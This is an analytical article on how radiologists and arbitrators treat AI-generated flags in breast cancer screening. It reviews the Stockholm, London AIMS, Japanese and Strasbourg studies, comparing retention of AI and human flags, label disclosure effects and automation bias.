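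Panel members may also have been defending their own earlier readings. If two readers and two panel members had been chosen at random from the 11 radiologists, at least one radiologist would have done both jobs in about 35% of cases, and more often when fewer people were on duty. A reader who returned as a panel member had always passed a case flagged only by AI, but was equally likely to have flagged or passed a case flagged by only one radiologist. Reluctance to change one's mind would therefore count against lone AI flags more than against lone radiologist flags. The researchers recorded who made each reading and who sat on each panel, so they could test this by comparing panels with and without a returning reader.

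Some cases flagged only by AI may never have reached a panel. Under the protocol, the second radiologist was to record an opinion, then switch on the AI's output and enter a joint decision, which had to be a flag if either the radiologist or the AI had flagged the case. If the second radiologist entered a pass anyway and the first had also passed the case, it never went to a panel, but the analysis still counted it as a lone AI flag without a recall. There may have been few such cases or none, since the 2023 paper counts every flagged woman as having gone to a consensus discussion. About 1,280 of the 1,886 lone AI flags would have had to bypass the panels to account for the whole difference in recall shares.

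### The claim that radiologists were wrong

Lars Grimm of Duke University Medical Center wrote the accompanying editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines* (2025). In the passages AuntMinnie quotes, Grimm is more careful than the title. He writes that longer follow-up will assess how many cancers the panels missed, and that more work in different settings is needed to understand how AI tools affect radiologists' decisions.

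The trial does not establish either of the title's two claims, that the panels mistrusted AI and that they were wrong about lone AI flags. To show mistrust, a study would have to isolate the effect of knowing that a flag came from AI. The panels' decisions could be shown to be wrong if enough cancers were found among the 1,800 women they did not recall. The cases with two flags are stronger evidence against the panels, because they recalled more women on the weaker sign of cancer, but what they saw in the tissue could also explain this.

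Other accounts claimed more than the data showed. Lunit, which sells the AI system and reimbursed the hospital's trial costs, described a "trust gap" in a press release, *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025). It said that radiologists were less likely to recall women flagged by AI even though those women were more likely to have cancer. But the 22% PPV it cited applies to the 86 women the panels recalled, not to all 1,886 flagged only by the AI. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, inferred from the recall shares that radiologists are up to three times as likely to trust a human opinion as an AI's, which assumes that the flags were otherwise equal. Dembrower and colleagues used the more neutral phrase "differential reliance", although they too thought that the panels' behaviour might be hiding some of the AI's benefit.

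### Cancers among the women not recalled

The trial team planned to follow every woman for 23 months and then compare the panels' errors, including interval cancers, by the source of the flag. That period ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. In the March 2025 paper, the team still described the interval-cancer analysis as future work.

The existing figures give a benchmark for that analysis. The women the panels recalled on a lone radiologist flag had an average cancer risk of 3.4%, so if the panels used one cut-off for all lone flags, it was no higher than 3.4%. Every woman whose lone AI flag they overruled would then have had a risk below 3.4%, which allows for at most about 60 cancers among the 1,800. Finding more than 60 or so at the spots the AI had outlined would be strong evidence that the panels used a stricter cut-off for AI flags.

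A smaller total would not rule out bias against the AI, because a few high-risk women could be hidden among many healthy ones. The AI's scores could help find them. If, among the women whose AI flags the panels overruled, well over 3.4% of those with the highest scores turned out to have had cancer at the outlined spot, the panels had held the AI to a higher standard than a colleague. But the 3.4% is based on only 9 cancers, so the true limit could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

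## Why arbitrators overruled correct AI flags in two reader studies

The Stockholm team had not yet counted the cancers among women its panels did not recall. The London study by Warren and colleagues, part of the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) project, counted such cancers by using old mammograms from women whose later health was already known. Its arbitrators overruled AI flags on 93 women who had breast cancer or were diagnosed with it within 39 months. But in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check, the AI's boxes had missed the cancer.

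### What the London arbitrators saw

The researchers drew 25,000 women from each of two NHS centres and kept 45,602 after exclusions, which were almost always because the AI could not process the examination. They had both human readers' original decisions and ran Google's AI system on the same images, which gave them two versions of double reading for every woman. The human arm used the opinions of the original first and second readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's.

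Applying each centre's own arbitration rule produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two readers made new decisions on all 8,732. The original decisions were not reused for the human arm because people may decide differently in a study, where the outcome affects nobody's care. Having the same readers decide both arms removes most of that effect from the comparison.

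The readers were 18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers with an average of 13.5 years' experience. Only one had used AI before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases from another centre, each showing the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. The cases gave them at least a small sample of the AI's record, which the Stockholm panels did not get from their trial.

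They met outside working hours, in pairs that depended mainly on their working patterns, and received cases from both arms in mixed batches of ten. Each case followed the same steps:

1. The pair looked at the current mammograms and at those from the previous screening round, if there were any.
2. They then saw the opinions. In the human arm, these were on a sheet with both readers' comments and sketches. In the AI arm, a sheet with the first reader's opinion appeared at the same time as the AI's copy of the images, with boxes around suspicious areas.
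3. They went through a fixed sequence of image displays to the end before they could decide.
4. They scored each breast from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a recall, and drew a box around any area they wanted to have examined. They also recorded whether the earlier images had changed their decision and, in the AI arm, how satisfied they were with the AI's assessment.

The pairs saw the tissue before they saw anyone's opinion, so they had probably often formed a view of the case before the AI's box appeared.

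The arbitrators could also tell from the format which opinion was the AI's. Research radiographers had copied the original readers' comments and sketches onto new sheets to conceal the original outcome. To hide the source too, they would have had to redraw the sketches as boxes, and for 954 women the old paperwork showed no location to redraw. Warren and colleagues accept that knowing the source may have biased the arbitrators, and expect any bias to change as readers gain training and daily experience with AI.

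### How many flagged cancers survived arbitration

The table shows the share of women flagged by at least one of the arm's two readers and the share recalled after arbitration. The retention rate is the second share divided by the first. At the centre that arbitrated only cases on which the two readers disagreed, women flagged by both readers went straight to recall and count as retained.

| Women | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | Human arm: retention | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled | AI arm: retention |
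|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 93% | 99.1% | 92.3% | 93% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 38% | 32.4% | 8.8% | 27% |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 43% | 34.0% | 8.1% | 24% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 40% | 11.8% | 3.2% | 27% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 70. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a difference of 9. The study still met its main aim of showing that the AI arm's sensitivity and specificity were no more than 5 percentage points worse than the human arm's. But the AI had seemed able to bring many diagnoses forward, and arbitration removed most of that advantage.

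The loss was concentrated in the interval and next-round cancers. Of these combined, the pairs retained 21 of 51 in the human arm (41%) and 31 of 124 in the AI arm (25%). At the human arm's rate, they would have retained about 20 more in the AI arm. The gap is uncertain. If the two arms were independent samples, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 32 percentage points, but they are not quite independent because the first reader's flags appear in both.

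The gap between the human and AI arms also differed between the centres. At the centre that sent only discordant cases to arbitration, the pairs retained 7 of 22 later cancers (32%) in the human arm and 16 of 61 (26%) in the AI arm. At the centre that sent every flagged case, they retained 14 of 29 (48%) and 15 of 63 (24%). With so few cancers, this difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, flags raised by two colleagues, which only the second centre's arbitrators saw, may have been especially persuasive.

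For cancers found at the original screening, both arms retained 93%. This is weak evidence that arbitrators treat the sources equally, since human readers had already found all of these cancers and most were presumably easy to see. The original services had recalled all 352 women, but in the human arm the study's pairs did not recall 26 of them, despite seeing the same images and human opinions. Some correct flags are lost at arbitration because qualified people disagree, whether a human or AI raised the flag.

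### Where the AI's boxes were

Of the 93 women with cancer whose AI flags the pairs overruled, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. Experts who took no part in the arbitrations had marked where each cancer was, or where it later appeared. They had done so for 84 of the 93 women, and comparing their marks with the AI's boxes gave these results:

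- In 24 women, the AI had boxed the cancer in at least one view and marked nothing else.
- In 20 women, it had boxed the cancer but had also marked other areas.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had boxed one cancer and missed another.
- In 36 women, it had not boxed the cancer at all.

The count of 93 overruled cancers sounds worse than it is because it includes the last group. An arbitrator who dismisses a box around harmless tissue is right about the box, even if there is a tumour elsewhere. Recalling the woman might have led to an early diagnosis, but only if the clinic had found the tumour by chance.

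A correctly placed box did not always mark something a person could have seen. For the interval and next-round cancers, the experts knew where the tumour had turned up and marked that place on the older image. The tissue there may have shown an early sign or looked like the tissue around it. The experts also graded each lesion as obvious, subtle or very subtle, so breaking down the 48 correctly boxed cancers by grade would show how many the pairs could reasonably have seen.

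Warren and colleagues suggest that surplus boxes distracted the pairs. The women with overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women. But the 36 women whose cancers the AI missed had only false boxes, which raises the first average whether or not anyone was distracted. The many women with cancer whom the AI did not flag had no boxes, which lowers the second average. The 20 women with both a correct box and a false one are better evidence for distraction, although the 24 with only correct boxes show that distraction cannot explain every case.

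### What the earlier mammograms added

The AI system analyses only the current images, whereas the pairs could also look at those from the previous round. A spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one, so the earlier images gave the pairs a legitimate reason to disagree with the AI. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm.

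This evidence is suggestive, but it compares women with cancer to a mostly healthy group. Earlier images are missing mainly for women at their first screening, who may make up a larger share of the false alarms than of the cancers. If so, the overruled cancers would have had earlier images more often than the average arbitration, even if nobody had looked at those images. Comparing the overruled cancers with the AI-flagged cancers that the pairs recalled would avoid this problem.

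The difference was smaller in the pairs' own accounts. Among cases with earlier images, the pairs reported that those images had changed their decision for 65.7% of the 70 overruled cancers, compared with 60.0% of all AI-arm cases. With so few cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier images do seem to have mattered a great deal in general, and in these women they may have been falsely reassuring, since a slow-growing cancer can look much the same from one screening round to the next.

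The pairs also said they were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancers, against 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This adds little, because a pair that has just overruled a flag is likely to be dissatisfied with it. The useful comparison would be with healthy women whose AI flags the pairs overruled. If dissatisfaction was equally common among them, the pairs had no sense that these 93 cases differed from those of healthy women.

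### The false alarms that the pairs removed

The AI system flagged 3,124 healthy women, and after arbitration 2,307 of them (73.8%) were no longer due for recall. Warren and colleagues rightly weigh this benefit against the 93 cancers. The pairs' task was hard because 8,148 of their 8,732 arbitrations involved women without cancer.

The AI put at least one box on the images of 105 (28.3%) of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers. The pairs overruled 80 of those flags (76%), almost the same share as for healthy women. For cancers found at the original screening, they overruled only 13 of about 332 AI flags (4%). They were therefore very good at recognising cancers that other people had also been able to see. For the later cancers, looking at the images barely helped them separate women with cancer from women without it (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

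Misplaced boxes account for part of this, because a box in the wrong place is in effect a false alarm. The AI correctly located only about 57 of the 371 later cancers. But the pairs also overruled flags on 48 cancers that had a correct box. Even if those 48 included all 13 overruled cancers from the original screening, the other 35 were later cancers, so the pairs overruled at least 35 of the 57 correct flags, or about 60%.

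When arbitrators learn little from looking at the images themselves, the opinions already given should count for more. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, the risk of a later cancer was about 0.8% among all the women, about 3.3% among those the AI flagged, and only about 1.3% among those flagged in the human arm. That comparison is unfair to the human readers because it excludes the cancers they had caught. Still, AI flags helped predict cancers that nobody had yet found, and the pairs kept a smaller share of flags in the AI arm than in the human arm.

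Whether overruling the AI's flags did more good than harm depends on which cancers are counted. It spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each of the 93 cancers it dismissed, or about 48 if only the 48 cancers that the AI had boxed are counted. The invented example in the discussion of bias treated one missed cancer as equal to 32 needless recalls. By that weighting, overruling did more harm than good on the first count and more good than harm on the second. In the human arm, arbitration spared about 42 healthy women a recall for each flagged cancer it dismissed, but that figure doesn't take into account whether the human readers had marked the right spot.

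The results may also have an explanation that does not involve distrust. Before arbitration, the share of healthy women flagged ranged from 6.4% in one centre's human arm to 13.5% in the other centre's AI arm. After arbitration, it was between 3.0% and 3.6% in both arms at both centres. This would happen if the pairs relied mainly on their own reading of the images and recalled whatever looked suspicious enough to them. They would then reject most of the extra flags, and the arm with more flags would have the lower retention rate, whoever had raised them. Such pairs would be giving too little weight to any opinion about signs they could not see themselves, without being biased against AI in particular.

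Instructions can change how suspicious a finding must be for arbitrators to recall a woman. In the GEMINI study, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed AI flags on women whom the human readers had not recalled. The researchers told the panel to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, they based this threshold on the criteria that British reviewers use to judge past mammograms of women with interval cancers. The London pairs followed their normal arbitration practice.

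### How far the readers trusted the AI

After the study, 21 of the 22 readers answered a survey about how much they trusted the AI's information. One chose "did not trust at all", 15 chose "somewhat trusted", 4 chose "moderately trusted", 1 chose "very trusted", and none chose "extremely trusted".

These lukewarm answers are compatible with bias, but we would also expect them from readers who had judged the AI fairly. Each reader had taken part in about 480 AI-arm arbitrations on average, and 88% of the women the AI flagged had no cancer. The human readers' flags were no better, since about 91% of the women flagged in the human arm had no cancer. We would need to know how the same readers would rate a colleague's flags on the same scale to interpret their answers.

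Asked when they thought the AI was unreliable, 12 of the 21 readers said that it flagged too many calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium that are often harmless but can be an early sign of cancer. Twelve mentioned cases with earlier images. Six gave both answers, so 18 readers named at least one. The system really is limited in cases with earlier images, and a reader who gives less weight to its flags on unchanged tissue is using knowledge about the AI, as an unbiased arbitrator should. Doing the same for a new spot, or for a woman with no earlier images, would be a mistake.

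In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's account of the study, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on the 93 cancers, and call for work on building trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. They do not mention the misplaced boxes, which are reported in the study itself and weaken their interpretation. More trust would have helped the women whose cancers the AI had boxed, but for the other 36 it would have led to recalls for the wrong spot. Google built the AI system and its employees helped write the study, although a British public research funder paid for it.

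### Why the study cannot isolate the label effect

The arms of the London study differed in more than the source label. The AI flagged different women than the second human reader did, marked different spots and gave no written reasons. Any of these differences could have lowered the retention rate even if the pairs had believed that every box came from a colleague.

The second human readers, unlike the AI, could also see the first reader's opinion. When they flagged a case the first reader had passed, they may have already considered that opinion and rejected it. Arbitrators might reasonably give more weight to such a flag than to one the AI produced without that information.

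A comparison within the AI arm avoids some of these problems, because the pairs knew the source of both opinions in every case. Subtracting the AI's flags from the arm's totals leaves 36 cancers flagged only by the first reader. The pairs recalled only 12 of these women, far fewer than if they had simply trusted colleagues and ignored the AI. Among the later cancers, they kept 6 of the 19 flagged only by the first reader (32%) and 25 of the 105 flagged by the AI, with or without the first reader (24%). The numbers are too small to show whether the pairs treated the two sources differently.

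### A Japanese study in which senior readers more often sided with a junior colleague

Nakai, Miyagi and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence As a Second Reader for Screening Mammography*, tested a different kind of arbitration at a Japanese screening centre. In Japan, the second reader, not a third person, usually settles disagreements. The study used 278 cases, 90 of them with cancer, and paired five junior readers with five senior ones. Christopher Kelly, Lin Yang and Daniel Golden helped to write both this study and the London one, so the two are not independent.

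Each reader first read the cases alone. At least three months later, in the ordinary double-reading arm, the seniors read them again, this time with the junior's opinion. In the AI arm, the senior was needed only when the AI and the junior disagreed, which happened in 29% of cases. According to a trade summary, *AI Dual Read Breast Cancer Screening* (2024), the seniors then gave two decisions, one after seeing only the junior's opinion and another after seeing both the junior's and the AI's.

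The seniors sided with the junior in 63% of these arbitrations and with the AI in 37%. They almost certainly knew which opinion was the AI's, because they already knew the junior's when the AI's was added. According to the trade summary, siding with the junior led to more missed cancers, and siding with the AI led to slightly more false alarms. This resembles the London result, but the 63% covers AI passes as well as AI flags, so it is not the rate at which seniors overruled flags.

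On average, the AI's opinion deserved more weight than a junior's usually would. Reading alone, it had significantly higher specificity than nine of the ten readers, including all five seniors, with similar sensitivity. Although the seniors mostly sided with the juniors, Nakai and colleagues found that the AI arm's sensitivity was 7.6 percentage points higher than that of ordinary double reading, while its specificity was 3.4 points lower. The London study found almost no gain in sensitivity after arbitration. One likely reason for the difference is that the Japanese study counted only cancers confirmed within 12 months, so it had few of the later cancers that the London pairs could not see. In addition, a third of its cases had cancer, which makes any flag more likely to be right than in ordinary screening.

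*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found, in data on 83,265 Scottish examinations, that second readers were less likely to agree with first readers less experienced than themselves. If the Japanese seniors were similarly sceptical of their juniors, they were even more sceptical of the AI.

But the order in which the opinions arrived favoured the junior. A senior who had already decided after seeing the junior's opinion had to change that decision to side with the AI, and people are often reluctant to change a decision, whatever the source of the new opinion. Seniors and juniors also had similar training, so a senior who ignored both opinions would probably still have agreed with the junior more often than with the AI. Each senior had already read the same cases alone, so the researchers could measure how often those first readings matched the junior's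 in the disputed cases. If the share was also about 63%, the seniors were probably just following their own judgement.

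## What changed when readers were told the first opinion came from AI

The London and Japanese arbitrators knew, or could work out, which opinion was the AI's, so neither study could show how that knowledge affected their decisions. In an experiment at Strasbourg University Hospital, Sossavi and colleagues had radiologists review mammograms already marked by another reader, and withheld the source of the marks in a random half of cases. The radiologists corrected more of the first reader's mistakes when they knew the source. Across both conditions, they dismissed 13 correct AI flags on breasts with cancer, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not.

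### How the Strasbourg experiment worked

The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Some of the 85 had more than one tumour, so there were 95 cancers in all. The readers had no access to earlier mammograms.

Five radiologists with 1 to 25 years' experience and Breast-SlimView, an AI system from the French company Hera-MI, marked suspicious areas as first readers. Hera-MI employs one of the study's authors. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist, and its sensitivity was 83.6% against the radiologists' 84.3%. But it marked many more healthy breasts, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5%. The paper's abstract makes the AI look better by giving a specificity of 79.5%, which is the figure for the final decisions, after a second reader had corrected the AI's marks.

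Four other radiologists, with 3 to 18 years' experience, served as second readers and made the final decisions. Each reviewed all 220 women's cases once and could confirm a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. For each reader and case, the researchers randomly assigned whether the marks came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists, and separately randomised whether the reader was told which. All marks appeared as plain boxes centred on the suspicious spot.

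Each breast counted as a separate reading, so 4 readers judging both breasts of 220 women made 1,760 readings. The AI was the first reader in half of them.

Before starting, the second readers worked through ten practice cases and received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. Two of the four had also used the product at work. They therefore had some idea how far to trust the marks in a case labelled "AI", and a change in their behaviour could be a sensible use of that knowledge.

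Unlike arbitrators, who have two conflicting opinions, the Strasbourg readers had a single opinion to accept or reject, and they saw every case, including those where the first reader had marked nothing. The experiment can show how people with the final say respond to an AI's opinion, but not how they choose when an AI and a colleague disagree.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The table shows what the second readers did with each kind of first opinion.

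| First reader's opinion | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 32 | 20 (error corrected) | 38% |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 201 | 193 (error corrected) | 49% |
| Passed a healthy breast | 943 | 55 (error introduced) | 6% |
| Flagged a breast with cancer | 303 | 13 (error introduced) | 4% |

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 errors and introduced 68 new ones, which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 82.9%. Of these corrections, 193 removed false alarms. Accuracy counts removing a false alarm and catching a missed cancer equally, although a screening service would value catching the cancer far more.

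### What disclosure did to the corrections

Second readers who knew the source of the first opinion had a correction rate of 19.1%, compared with 13.6% for those who did not (p = 0.029). These rates appear to be shares of all readings of breasts that the AI had read first. Each half of the experiment had 440 such readings, and 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 match both the percentages and the reported test statistic (z = 2.19). The rates can't be shares of the first readers' errors, since second readers corrected 48% of all errors. If this interpretation is right, disclosure led to 24 more corrections per 440 readings.

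However, 440 is also the number of times a second reader examined a woman with the source disclosed, if both breasts count as one case and both types of first reader are included. The abstract attributes the rise to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the results section mentions only knowing the first reader's identity. If the comparison included both types of first reader, some of the extra corrections may have come from cases in which the second reader learned that a colleague had made the marks.

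The study's regression models have the same limitation, because they combine cases labelled "AI" with cases labelled "human". With the type of first reader, the first reader's correctness and breast density held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were 1.58 times as high with disclosure as without it (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.14). When the first reader's correctness was not held constant, the odds ratio was 1.42, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from roughly 80% to 85%. This second estimate is better evidence that disclosure helped, because it counts the errors that readers introduced as well as those they corrected.

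Isolating the effect of the "AI" label would require an interaction test of whether disclosure changed decisions more when the AI had read first than when a person had. The main text of the article reports no such test. The "human" label could plausibly have mattered too, since a colleague's experience affected second readers' agreement in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In Strasbourg, however, "human" covered both a radiologist in the first year of practice and one with 25 years of experience, so the second reader learned little from the label about the first reader's experience. That makes a large effect of the "human" label less likely, though only an interaction test could rule it out.

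The p-value of 0.029 is also too low if the 440 readings are single breasts. The test treats the readings as independent, but a second reader examined both of a woman's breasts together and under the same label. Someone who had just rejected a mark on the left breast may have been more sceptical of one on the right. In the worst case, where both breasts always had the same result, the effective sample would halve and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. The regression models allow for correlation within each woman and still indicate a benefit from disclosure. But there were only four second readers, so it is hard to know whether other radiologists would respond similarly.

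The experiment probably understates how differently "AI" and "human" labels affect decisions, because readers saw either the true source or no source. Readers who saw no label might have assumed the mark was about equally likely to come from AI or a human, and treated it accordingly. Labeling an AI mark "human" might have changed decisions more, but would have meant deceiving the readers.

### Why AI-first decisions were worse overall

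Replacing a human first reader with the AI lowered the accuracy of the final decisions from 85.0% to 80.8%, an odds ratio of 0.75. Sossavi and colleagues call this the total effect, which combines a difference in the quality of the first opinion with any difference in how the second reader responded to it. The total effect would matter to a screening service deciding whether to buy the system at this threshold. If 0.6% of women had cancer, as in ordinary screening, the researchers estimate that AI-first reading would produce 208 recalls per 1,000 screens and human-first reading 168. Both are several times the recall rate in English screening, perhaps because the readers expected a lot of cancer and had no earlier images to reassure them.

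The controlled direct effect is meant to isolate the second reader's response by comparing final decisions after an AI opinion and a human opinion that were both right, or both wrong. The odds ratio for AI-first compared with human-first was 2.14 (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), so second readers made better decisions after an AI opinion. For a woman with fatty breasts, the model's estimates imply that a second reader who wasn't told the source of the first opinion would correct a wrong human opinion about 26% of the time and a wrong AI opinion about 43% of the time. Revealing the source would raise the figure for the AI opinion to 54%.

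The two effects are compatible. The AI made more mistakes than the human first readers. The second readers caught a larger share of the AI's mistakes, but too many remained.

Sossavi and colleagues conclude that second readers scrutinised the AI's opinions more closely. But some wrong opinions are much easier to correct than others. A radiologist working as first reader usually goes wrong where the tissue misleads people, so it may mislead the second reader too. The AI also makes mistakes on tissue that would fool few radiologists. When two experts later reviewed its 304 false marks, they found 33 on macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits) and 23 on tissue where they could see no abnormality. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on macrocalcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

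Second readers could therefore have corrected more of the AI's mistakes even if they ignored the source. Randomisation does not solve this problem, because the researchers randomised who read first, not which cases that reader got wrong. When the comparison is limited to wrong first opinions, the human readers' cases are mostly difficult, while the AI's are a mixture of difficult and easy. Repeating the analysis on the concealed half would show how much of the odds ratio of 2.14 remains when readers are not told the source.

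The model also applies a single odds ratio to right and wrong first opinions, so it assumes that second readers became better both at rejecting the AI's mistakes and at keeping its correct opinions. But a reader who distrusts all AI flags will reject more true ones as well as more false ones. The model therefore can't establish the abstract's statement that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect AI opinion as an incorrect human one. That would require separate estimates for right and wrong opinions, and ideally for flags and passes as well.

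The counts of false alarms also differ, without explanation. The first readers' reported specificities imply about 305 in the 1,760 readings, but the table of outcomes contains 394. Chance in assigning cases is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 90, so the two sets of figures may define a false alarm differently. The controlled direct effect is sensitive to such a difference because it depends on classifying each first opinion as right or wrong.

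### The 13 correct flags that second readers dismissed

All 13 correct flags that second readers dismissed came from the AI. The following counts are not in the article, but they reproduce the published sensitivities and specificities for both groups.

| Readings of breasts with cancer | Human read first | AI read first |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 172 | 196 |
| Missed by both readers | 16 | 16 |
| Flagged by the first reader, dismissed by the second | 0 | 13 |
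| Flagged in the final decision | 156 | 167 |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 90.7% | 85.2% |

The dismissals account for the entire shortfall in sensitivity. If the second readers had kept those 13 flags, AI-first reading would have had a sensitivity of 91.8%, slightly above human-first reading. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of AI-first decisions to the AI's lower specificity. Lower specificity explains the extra false alarms, but the additional missed cancers came from second readers dismissing correct AI flags.

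The AI had correctly flagged between 160 and 180 of the 196 breasts, depending on how many of the 20 misses that second readers corrected were the AI's. The second readers therefore dismissed 7% or 8% of its correct flags. The human first readers had made at least 136 correct flags, and the second readers dismissed none of them. In the London study, arbitrators overruled about 4% of AI flags on cancers found at the original screening. That group is the most comparable because all the Strasbourg cancers had also been detected at screening.

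Six of the 13 dismissals occurred when second readers hadn't been told the source, and the boxes around AI and human marks looked the same. If knowing the source had caused the dismissals, most of them should have occurred when it was disclosed. All six dismissed flags came from AI, which would happen only 2% or 3% of the time if readers were equally likely to dismiss a correct flag from either source. Something in the AI's marks, or in the tissue they pointed to, seems to have made them easier to dismiss.

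The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries (areas that look denser than the matching part of the other breast), with a median size of 11 mm. Of the 102 AI marks that the reviewing experts classed as asymmetries or areas of increased density, only 3 were cancer, compared with 92 of the 121 marks on masses. A second reader who dismissed a faint density without knowing who had marked it would usually have been right, even though more than a third of the women in the sample had cancer.

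False marks elsewhere may also have distracted the second readers, as Warren and colleagues suspected in London. In one case shown in the article, the AI marked a cancer in the right breast and a harmless spot in the left, and the second reader rejected the cancer. Sossavi and colleagues suggest boxes that were too large or too small could have had the same result.

However, a split of seven to six is very weak evidence about the label, because it is compatible with disclosure making dismissals four times as common or reducing them to a third. The 13 dismissals also count readings rather than separate tumours. Every second reader of a given mammogram saw the same AI marks, so one faint or badly placed box could have led several readers to dismiss the same cancer, whereas the human marks came from five different people. In another example from the article, a reader rejected correct AI marks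 in both breasts of the same woman, which accounts for two of the 13. The 2% or 3% chance assumes the dismissals were independent, so the true figure must be higher.

The second readers may sometimes have guessed the source when it was hidden. A box around normal tissue or a large, harmless calcification would look like an AI's work to someone who had just read a summary of the AI's typical mistakes. If the readers did guess, distrust of the AI could also have contributed to the six dismissals made when the source was hidden. Asking them to guess the source after each case would have helped to test this, but the article describes no such check.

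### Other studies that hid or withheld the AI's opinion

A trial of brain ultrasound in newborn babies checked whether readers could guess the source of the first opinion. In Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists made a second diagnosis after a first reading by either an AI system or a junior radiologist. The source was chosen at random, and the seniors weren't told which it was. When asked, they identified it correctly in 26.8% of cases, incorrectly in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. About 52% of their guesses were correct, which is close to chance.

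The ultrasound system's opinion may be easier to disguise than marks on a mammogram. The system selects standard views from a video and judges whether the baby has a severe lesion, so it is less likely to be identified by a box drawn where no person would draw one. A breast screening experiment could reduce such clues by showing arbitrators only "recall" or "no recall" for each reader, but then arbitrators wouldn't be told where the suspicious spot is.

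*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) also used blinding to compare AI with sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. Trials that conceal the source from everyone can compare how people respond to the content of AI and human opinions, but they cannot measure the effect of labelling the source because no reader sees a label. The Strasbourg design is more informative about that effect because it randomised disclosure as well as the first reader.

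The LIBRA trial in Leeds randomised whether arbitrators saw the AI's opinion at all. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), two human readers examined every mammogram without seeing the output of Mia, Kheiron's AI system. In a random half of cases, arbitrators received Mia's opinion along with the two human ones. In the other half, Mia was to analyse the images only after the decisions had been made. The researchers planned to include about 6,876 screens, enough to produce 1,320 arbitrations.

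LIBRA's main outcome is how much more often arbitrators agree with Mia when they can see its opinion. The control group provides the baseline rate of agreement that the Japanese study did not report. But every arbitrator who receives Mia's opinion also knows its source, so the trial can measure only the combined influence of the opinion and its label. The comparison also needs care because a flag raised only by Mia sends a case to arbitration in one group but not the other. The registry gives August 2025 as the intended publication date, but no results appear to have been published.

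Researchers can also simulate an arbitrator who doesn't know the AI's opinion. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using photographs of the retina that three specialists had each assessed alone. When the AI and one specialist disagreed, the researchers used another specialist's existing assessment as the arbitrator's decision. The final decision was therefore a majority vote among three opinions, and an AI label could not have influenced the arbitrator.

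Even so, this procedure discarded many correct flags. For age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, the AI alone detected 882 of 949 diseased images, a sensitivity of 92.9%. After arbitration with one pair of specialists, sensitivity fell to 84.2%. Allowing for the few AI misses that these specialists corrected, they must have outvoted at least 85 of the AI's 882 correct flags, or nearly 10%. With the other two pairs, sensitivity after arbitration was 91.6% and 95.0%, so the result depended heavily on which specialists took part. The specialists' own assessments also helped define which images counted as diseased, so the exact figures are less certain. But because the specialists never saw the AI's flags, losses of this size can evidently occur without distrust of AI.

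## When people defer to AI advice, and what the label adds

The arbitrators in Stockholm and London overruled most of the AI's flags, but an arbitrator could also err by siding with the AI. Such an arbitrator would recall healthy women whom the AI had flagged, and dismiss cancers that a colleague had flagged and the AI had not. The main reason to expect these mistakes is that radiologists in experiments often repeated an AI's errors when they read images alongside its advice.

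### Radiologists who repeated an AI's mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten of these suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

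| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

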